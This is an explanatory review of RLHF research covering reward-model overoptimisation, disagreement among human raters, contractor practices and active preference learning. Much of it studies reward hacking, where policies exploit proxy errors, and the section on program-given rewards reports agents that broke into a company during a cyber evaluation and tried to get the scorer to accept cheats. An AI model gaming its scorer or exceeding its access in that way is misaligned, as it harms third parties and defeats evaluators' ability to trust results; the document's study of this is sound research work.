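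They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is good evidence for its shape, at least in this setting. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports overoptimisation in RLHF, in direct preference methods and in selection among finished responses.

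### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain a fall in true quality. Suppose that a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and that quality accounts for three quarters of the score's variance. A response that scores 2 points above the mean is then, on average, 1.5 points above the mean in true quality. Choosing responses with higher scores therefore always improves quality on average, but by less than the increase in score.

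Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after length stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to such out-of-distribution errors, but this is their interpretation, since they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

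One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a muddled sentence about a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.90 for the tornado sentence, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

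Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward began to fall. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have large effects because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.48 to 1.86. A larger policy did not have a comparable effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at nearly the same divergence.

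More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest attainable gold reward grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. M comparisons can give information about at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of such draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

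Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97–99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. By the fitted formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises peak reward by about nine tenths as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000, but requires ten times as many new labels. The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M. For best-of-n, a developer who doubles the comparisons can justify choosing among at most about twice as many responses. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula on human preferences or by training a policy.

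The KL penalty is a standard part of the training recipe, but strengthening it did not raise the peak gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a given divergence, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score but the same gold reward. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. It can therefore keep a policy from going past the peak if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. Gao and colleagues caution that their findings about the penalty may depend heavily on their training settings.

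### What a simulated human leaves out

The experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but they cannot measure how far the gold model is from what people want. The gold model inherits mistakes from its labellers and adds some of its own. In the sponge example, the best of 30,000 responses described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above the sponge. GPT-4o's flattery came from the same kind of gap, between users' ratings and what users wanted, so even a perfect copy of those ratings would not have prevented it.

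A simulated judge is also more consistent than people are. The gold model's labels never contradicted each other, whereas InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed. Aouad and colleagues tested whether this matters by drawing labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them. They found the same trend, with a slightly looser fit. Gao and colleagues' experiments may also underestimate overoptimisation because their gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3. If related models make the same mistakes, the gold model will miss some of the proxy's errors.

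### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one model's mistakes should gain little from the others. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores that Coste and colleagues introduced in 2024: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The second and third methods give lower scores than the mean to responses on which the models disagree.

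How much an ensemble helps depends on how far its members' errors coincide. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of J models has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², equivalent to about 1.7 independent models. Adding more models never brings it below 0.5σ², the equivalent of two. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage from picking the best of K responses by a term that grows with the square root of the product of this variance and log K. Under their assumptions, the bound is the same for the ensemble of five with about 2,150 responses as for a single model with 100, so the ensemble delays overoptimisation but does not prevent it.

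Pessimistic rules do not correct shared errors either. If all five models overrate long answers by the same amount, neither taking the lowest score nor penalising variance will correct the error. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can expose such an error, because the same scores would result if long answers really were that much better. Detecting it takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that verifies the answer. Afrin and Shihab also note that in earlier experiments, ensembles were more useful when their members already differed before reward-model training.

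### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Retraining the reward model on the policy's current outputs addresses out-of-distribution errors more directly. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to k rounds of retraining, assuming that α and β stayed the same and the distances from each round added together. The gold reward would then be d(α − β log d + β log k), so its peak would be k times as high as with a single round. They did not expect this to hold for large k.

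In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF and found a much smaller benefit. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the proxies 70 million, and they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts in each round. After one round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 ended up worse than they started. After four rounds, gold rewards stayed positive even at that distance. But the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

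Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, which fits the earlier finding that more data helps. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, although their datasets were no larger, so the source of the comparisons evidently mattered as well as their number. Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from its supervised version in every round. A policy that had already overoptimised generally failed to recover with further training, even with a better reward model. The k-round formula instead assumes that each round stops early and the next one builds on it, so the experiment is not a strict test of that formula.

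Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds into ensembles. At 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores worked no better than using the newest model alone. At 160 million, taking either the mean or the lowest score worked considerably better, and nearly as well as pooling the data.

### Larger and cleaner preference sets

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, set out to improve the comparisons themselves. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and kept 26 million for training. People checked a small share under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. The researchers trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. Language models labelled these, using similar human-checked pairs as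 examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. For the remaining millions, a fully automatic filter compared the existing labels with the judgements of the reward models trained so far.

Liu and colleagues then trained eight reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The smaller model used a newer base, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a 3-billion-parameter version from the same Llama family as the 70-billion-parameter model scored 77.1. Better data can evidently bring some of the gains that Gao and colleagues got from larger reward models, at least for accuracy.

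A reward model that scores well on benchmarks may still hold up poorly under optimisation, though. Liu and colleagues found that when models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, the most common test, their scores on other benchmarks did not reliably improve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also distinguishes a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons from the performance of the policy trained on it. The two can differ because training changes the policy's responses to suit the reward model's weaknesses, while the responses in a benchmark stay the same. Some of the seven benchmarks require choosing the best of several responses, which is closer to optimisation, but those responses are also fixed in advance. Measuring how far the 26 million pairs move the peak would require optimising a policy against these reward models and judging the results independently.

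### When a program gives the reward

A program that checks results is a proxy too, and a capable model may look for its errors. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a sustained effort to get the scorer to accept cheats.

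This happened in an evaluation, so it is not a data point on Gao and colleagues' curves. But training that rewarded whatever such a scorer accepted would reinforce the same behaviour. In 2022 Gao and colleagues left out policies that actively manipulate their proxy, because their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold once models could.

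## How reliable the people giving the feedback are

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often choose differently, as InstructGPT's labellers did more than a quarter of the time. Developers usually treat the disagreement as noise and average the labels, which works if the raters want the same thing and make random mistakes. But collecting more labels won't reveal a flaw that nobody had time to find, or settle what a model should do when people want different things from it.

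### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, measured agreement among experts in mental health, where a bad answer can be fatal. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or heavy drinking, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

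Three certified psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience rated all 360 responses without knowing which model had written them. They scored each response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Two safety factors covered how severe any harm from the response could be and how likely it was. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response states the model's limits and recommends professional help. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales and practising together, and each gave an interview afterwards.

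Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance).

The ICC would be 1 if all raters agreed on the score for each response. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. Averaging the scores of k raters raises reliability to k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]. The last column of the table uses this formula to calculate how many psychiatrists' scores would need to be averaged to reach excellent reliability.

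| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 9 |

The figure of 0.087 means that less than a tenth of the variation in the boundaries scores reflects differences between the responses. A reward model trained on single scores like these would need a great many of them to learn even the raters' average opinion. It also has no information about who gave each score, so if the strictest psychiatrist happened to rate most of the answers about suicide, the model would learn to give such answers low scores.

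The ICC is a harsh measure for this purpose, though, because it counts differences in raters' general strictness as disagreement. Suppose one rater gives three responses 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. They rank the responses identically, yet the ICC is 0.33. In preference training, a rater compares responses to the same prompt, so general strictness cancels out. Some of the disagreement in this study came from differences in strictness, as psychiatrist A's scores averaged 4.19 and psychiatrist C's 3.64. The ICC also falls when the responses differ little. C's average scores for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, so the low ICCs for those factors may partly reflect how rarely the models wrote anything dangerous.

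### Where the psychiatrists diverged, and why

Raters disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (scores were 0.602 points from the raters' mean, on average) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (0.461). The gap between the suicide and attention deficit responses is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Jafari and colleagues find it troubling that experts agree least where mistakes are most dangerous, and suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and in how directive they think a model should be.

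In the interviews, A said they always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another. Their standards for boundaries differed most. C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. C scored 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

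Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible philosophies, so more training would only make them conform. The interviews partly support this, but the scoring guide may also have contributed to the disagreement. Under the guide, a response scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the model's role and includes a referral where needed. A response with a referral, no disclaimer and no overstepping fits neither description. C seems to have scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more if they had been asked separately whether the response states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They could still disagree about whether a disclaimer matters, but the developer would know exactly what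 they disagreed about.

A 5 on the harm scales means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean that C found the responses safer than the others did. Jafari and colleagues also misread these scores in their explanation, taking them to mean that C found the responses more dangerous, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we can't tell how often they would have contradicted themselves.

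Even so, a better scoring guide is unlikely to remove all the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Those clinicians had met the patients, whereas the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had to imagine who would read each response. The paper presents its result as proof, from one careful study, that experts can disagree this much, and calls for other panels to repeat it.

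### When two schools of judgement meet in one reward

Suppose half of a developer's raters want a model to keep a distressed person talking, and the other half want it to state its limits and refer the person to a professional. Both groups consider any score below 4 unacceptable.

| Reply | Engagement school | Referral school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm conversation, no disclaimer | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
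| Disclaimer and referral, little warmth | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Some warmth, a vague disclaimer | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A reward model trained on average scores will score the third reply highest, though both schools reject it. Similarly, in 163 cases in the psychiatrists' data, A gave a response 4 for boundaries and C gave it 2. The average is 3, which the scoring guide describes as a partial disclaimer in a slightly over-directive response, but neither psychiatrist thought that described what they had read.

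Comparing replies in pairs gives a different result from the same opinions. Each school's favourite is the other's last choice, so every pair splits evenly and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same reward. Training then leaves the policy unchanged, but any small bias in the data can decide the outcome.

If the engagement school supplies 60% of the comparisons instead of half, its favourite scores 0.27 above the mixed reply and 0.54 above the referral. With a KL weight β of 0.1, a policy that initially gives each reply a third of the time ends up giving the engagement school's favourite 93% of the time. As with flattery, training amplifies a modest majority, and that majority may exist only because of whom the data supplier happened to recruit.

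### The people who rate ChatGPT

Two reports by the news site 404 Media in September 2026 describe how OpenAI collects some of its human feedback. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the full report, adds that the contractors write down what the user was trying to do, then score several versions of the reply from one to seven. They see a summary of the user's past interactions, but no username.

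Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that the contractors' instructions discourage emojis, patronising tones and claims to human experience. For example, the model may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". Contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise assess factual accuracy, so a reply with a less obvious error could still score well. Raters told to look for flattery can catch it where users would reward it with a thumbs-up. One contractor said that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict one another. Raters who follow different versions will disagree even if they are careful.

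OpenAI's replies to 404 Media were mostly about privacy. The company said it filters out personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. According to International Business Times, it did not directly answer whether it had explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website where it says people may review content to improve its models.

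The second report concerns contractors who used a chatbot to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes rules that forbid any use of AI on the projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors he interviewed about OpenAI's projects said that people had lost their jobs for breaking this rule. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. The staff who check others' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They may not use AI-detection software, which is described as unreliable in the rules. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone once it confirms that they have used AI to complete a task.

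A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These few anonymous accounts do not establish how common either practice is.

Random clicks do limited damage. If careful raters prefer one answer 73% of the time and a fifth of all labels are random, the answer still wins 68% of comparisons. The difference in reward shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.8 but keeps its sign, and more labels can make up for the lost precision. Chatbot ratings are a harder problem, because contractors who consult the same chatbot will share its mistakes. They will also agree with one another more often, so a developer who judged raters by their agreement would favour them. Many developers deliberately use language models as judges, but in that case they know which labels came from people.

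Questions with known answers can expose random clicking, though a rater who uses a chatbot may still answer them correctly. Showing a rater the same pair again a few days later will expose inconsistency. Better working conditions might also help. The contractor with the termination letter said the work brought no joy, and a Project Lily reviewer called theirs "very rote".

### Differences that are hard to see

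Even conscientious raters can miss important differences between two responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons why raters might split almost evenly. The responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

In Xing's model of a comparison,

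log odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

The default covers habits such as choosing the first answer or the more familiar format. If the default is zero and response A is truly better by 3, raters with full attention (1) choose A 95% of the time. With attention of 0.1, they choose it only 57% of the time, and a reward model infers a difference of 0.3. Even finding out which response is better then takes about a hundred times as many labels, because the number needed grows with one over the square of the attention.

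Uneven attention can also put responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. B and C have the same format, so C's error stands out beside B but is hard to see beside A. Raters choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 55% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair is compared 100 times, B wins 121 times and A wins 107. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins when all pairs are compared equally often, so it puts B first. Xing proves that no statistical method can recover the responses' true values from the choices alone without further assumptions about attention.

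Xing finds a related pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, which contain larger cyclic inconsistencies than chance would produce. A single score per model cannot represent these cycles. They are weaker evidence for limited attention than they may seem, because groups of voters with different values can also produce them.

When raters' attention is limited, it helps to give them more time or better tools, or to use checkers with relevant knowledge. These changes can reveal things that a rater would miss by repeating the same quick judgement. In the earlier experiments on misleading outputs, evaluators who had only a few minutes approved many wrong answers. The people who checked labels for Skywork-Reward-V2 could use search engines. Recording how long each choice takes may also help. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times gave information about the size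 of a difference that the choices did not.

### Whose preferences the data contain

If people have read both answers carefully and still disagree, a developer needs to know who they are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was built to record this. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples chosen to represent the US and UK populations. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models and scored the responses. The researchers encouraged many of them to raise subjects that touched on their values or divided opinion.

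Because PRISM links each score to the profile of the participant who gave it, researchers can recompute results for different groups. Kirk and colleagues found that the models' ranking depended on whose scores they counted. But participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' scores can reflect what they asked about as well as what they like.

In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined the answers that raters choose between. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. If all the candidate answers express similar values, a rater with different values has no way to record them. Raters may then appear to agree only because the answers were so similar. Larger datasets collected in the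 same way have the same problem.

To fix this, they prompt a model for a set of answers that deliberately differ, instead of drawing each answer independently. In their experiments, this made it considerably easier for training methods to learn preferences that differ between people. They then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the five countries. More varied answers and better samples show a developer what people disagree about, but a single model still has to respond in some particular way.

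Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their approach before they rate anything, and storing it with each score. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Choosing which approach to favor is harder for a general assistant, because it may not know whether a user is curious or in danger. Strict boundaries could drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones could leave someone in a crisis without a referral. A developer who averages the scores is also choosing between these risks, but doesn't have to explain or defend the choice.

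### What human judgement costs

Companies rarely publish what they pay for human data, and reliable reporting gives only scattered figures. The Project Lily contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour, but this is one person's pay for general rating work, not a price for specialists. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reports that Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data supplier whose customers had included Google and OpenAI. The investment shows how much the business is worth to a developer, but it is little help in estimating the price of a label, because Meta also hired Scale's chief executive.

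Adding raters makes scores more reliable but raises the cost. As a rough estimate, if judging the responses to one prompt takes ten minutes and raters earn $50 an hour, each rater costs about $8 per prompt. For the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, one rater per prompt would cost about $275,000. Nine per prompt, the number needed for excellent reliability on the psychiatrists' pooled scores, would cost nearly $2.5 million. The supplier's margin would be extra, and a psychiatrist's time presumably costs more than $50 an hour. Using the same number of raters for every question would also waste money. Eight psychiatrists would be enough for a dependable average on active listening, but boundaries would take 32, and the result would still be an average of incompatible standards.

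## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

A careful human judgement can cost several dollars, so developers don't want to spend that money comparing two answers that mean the same thing. Active learning means choosing which examples to label so that each label teaches the model more. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier active methods for preference data cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. In an experiment with simulated raters, the paper's own method, developed at Google DeepMind, matched ordinary RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving on larger datasets, based on extending two fitted curves far past the data.

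### Four ways to use the same budget

Asghari and colleagues began with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, one of Google's open models, after supervised fine-tuning but before any RLHF. They drew 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects from an internal collection, plus 1,000 prompts for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. For each training prompt, a rater saw two responses and picked one, and the choices arrived in batches of 64. The four algorithms they compared used similar update rules, and their reward models and policies were about the same size.

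| Algorithm | Source of the responses | When the models learn | Pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Once, after all the choices are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained model | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Two random responses |
| Online | The current model | After every 64 choices | Two random responses out of 16 |
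| Information-directed | The current model | After every 64 choices | The most informative two out of 16 |

Periodic RLHF resembles the repeated rounds that Wolf and colleagues studied. Shorter periods work better but require more computation, because every round retrains both models from scratch. Online RLHF avoids this by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

As Wolf and colleagues' experiment suggested, fresh responses help even if nobody selects among them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for DPO. If the batches are large enough, each update moves the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next batch contains more of the responses the ideal policy would write. To bring the error down to ε, online DPO needs a number of labels proportional to ln(1/ε), while any offline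 method needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the labels needed online and multiplies those needed offline by 100. The proof assumes a simplified linear model and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but it gives a reason to expect online training's advantage to grow with the amount of data.

### How the information-directed method picks a pair

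Each cycle of the best-performing algorithm has five steps:

1. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 responses, drawing every token from the five most probable ones.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward heads predicts, for each of the 120 possible pairs, how likely the rater is to choose the first response.
3. The rater sees the pair for which these 100 predictions vary most.
4. The 64 choices update the main reward model and then each head in the ensemble.
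5. The policy trains on the pair the rater saw and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores under the updated reward model. It also trains on high- and low-scoring responses to 64 new prompts, without asking a rater about them.

A head is a small network that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a reward. All the heads share one language model, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member's reward is the main estimate plus the outputs of two small networks, one trained and one left at its random starting values. Where there are many choices to learn from, the trained network can learn to cancel the random one, and the members' predictions converge. On unfamiliar responses, the random networks' outputs are not cancelled, so the predictions differ more.

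With three members and two candidate pairs, the rule works like this:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Pair B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.087 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for pair B is (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.4²)/3 = 0.087. A rule that used only the mean prediction would treat the pairs alike, since both means are close to 50%. But the members all give pair A roughly even odds, perhaps because the answers are equally good, so a label would mostly record chance. They disagree about which answer in pair B is better, so the rater sees that pair. If the rater picks the first response, member 3, which gave it a 10% chance, gets the largest correction.

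In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the task is to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

The rule measures variance in the probability of a choice, not in the reward. This matters because, as Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, asking people about a pair whose winner is already clear adds little information about which response wins, however uncertain the margin. Suppose the plausible differences in reward run from 2 to 6 for one pair and from −0.3 to 0.5 for another. The first range is five times as wide, but the same response wins everywhere in it. As choice probabilities, the ranges become 0.88 to 0.998 and 0.43 to 0.62, so the second pair is more uncertain.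 Zhao and Jun's own method goes further by dividing each pair's uncertainty by the estimated size of its reward difference.

### The affirmative nudge

Online RLHF has tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevent this with a small change to the policy update, the "affirmative nudge". Without the nudge, if the reward model gives the first response in a pair a probability p of winning, the update changes that response's log-probability in proportion to p − 1/2 and the other's in proportion to 1/2 − p. With p = 0.7, these terms are +0.20 and −0.20. The nudge adds a small constant to both. The paper does not give its value, but with 0.02 the terms would be +0.22 and −0.18.

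Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. A likely reason is that lowering one response's probability doesn't determine which responses become more likely instead. The probability can shift to text that neither the raters nor the reward model have scored, and the damage can accumulate over hundreds of updates. The nudge makes the policy slightly more likely, on balance, to write the kinds of response it already writes. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, had stabilised one of their training methods in a similar way, by shrinking only the negative rewards by a constant factor. Asghari and colleagues also tried stopping before the collapse and lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

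They also depart from the InstructGPT recipe by penalizing the policy for moving too far from a moving average of its own recent versions. The policy can therefore end up far from the starting model, as long as it changes gradually.

### A tenfold saving measured, a thousandfold one projected

The measure of success was the win rate, the average probability that the rater would choose the trained model's response over the starting model's on the 1,000 evaluation prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed method reached the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF over the whole experiment, so the tenfold reduction in choices comes from both constant updating and choosing which pairs to show. Asghari and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the benefit of choosing pairs.

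To project further, they fitted a curve to the results of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate and n the number of choices. The term 0.5(n/a)^(−b) is the rate at which the trained model still loses to the starting model. It equals one half when n = a, and each doubling of n multiplies it by 2^(−b), so b sets how fast the model improves.

The saving at n choices is the number of offline choices that would give the same win rate, divided by n. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₀ − 1), where b₁ is the exponent for the information-directed method and b₀ is the exponent for offline RLHF. If the exponents were equal, a tenfold saving would stay tenfold as n grew. The paper does not report the fitted values, but its two headline savings imply that b₁/b₀ is about 2.2, because the saving grows by a factor of about 100 as n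 grows by a factor of 50, from 20,000 to one million choices. The saving at one million choices would be about 230 if b₁/b₀ were 1.8 and about 2,400 if it were 2.4.

The experiment collected one choice for each of 200,000 training prompts, so estimating results at one million choices means extrapolating to five times the data. A thousandfold saving at that point means comparing with offline RLHF on one billion choices, so the offline curve has to be extrapolated to 5,000 times the number collected.

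The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%, though the tenfold result doesn't depend on this. Under Bradley–Terry, a response with a finite advantage in reward never wins with certainty, so real curves should level off below 100%. If offline RLHF levelled off below a win rate that the information-directed method can reach, no number of offline labels would reach that rate, and the saving in labels would be infinite. If the information-directed method levelled off early, the saving could be far smaller than projected.

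### Earlier evidence that more data brought little

Asghari and colleagues contrast their curves with the disappointing results of Hou and colleagues, who trained more than 20 models from the Chinese GLM family, with 9 to 200 billion parameters. When Hou and colleagues trained policies on over 200,000 prompts, scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly and then nearly levelled off, although the learned reward kept rising. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.5 using four responses per prompt, and to 53.6 using 16. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model, with the average improvement on reasoning tasks falling from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

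*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the final model worse. The paper attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

But Hou and colleagues left the reward model as it was when they varied the number of prompts for the policy, so they were not adding human judgement. When they trained the reward model on more data, it kept getting better at picking correct solutions to mathematics problems. New questions helped more than extra solutions to the same questions, and the improvement was nearly linear in the number of questions. However, these problems had known answers, and Hou and colleagues did not train policies with the improved reward models. Their experiments show diminishing returns from prompts and computing, but they do not show what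 more human comparisons would do for the final policy. Asghari and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the study as evidence that greatly increasing preference data brings insignificant gains.

### One model as both rater and judge

The DeepMind experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. The model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses and sampled each choice from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The same model also calculated the final win rates, so a policy that exploits its errors will score higher, as in earlier work with simulated raters.

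Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator is much larger than the Gemma models, so its choices are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. This addresses the worry that the task was too easy, but not the fact that a simulator has a single set of preferences, while a panel of people may hold incompatible ones. A few of the paper's examples suggest real improvement. In a word problem about walking speeds, the offline model made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the four options was right, while the information-directed model found the correct distance of 50 km. But the paper presents its examples as simple and extreme cases, so they reveal little about typical responses.

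Human raters would also slow the method down. Using 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 312 updates, each of which has to wait for the raters. Lambert describes a typical contract with weekly deliveries for six weeks, which would allow six updates. Kim and colleagues propose a carefully designed mixture of responses that, in their theory, needs only two rounds of collection. If that works in practice, it would suit human raters much better.

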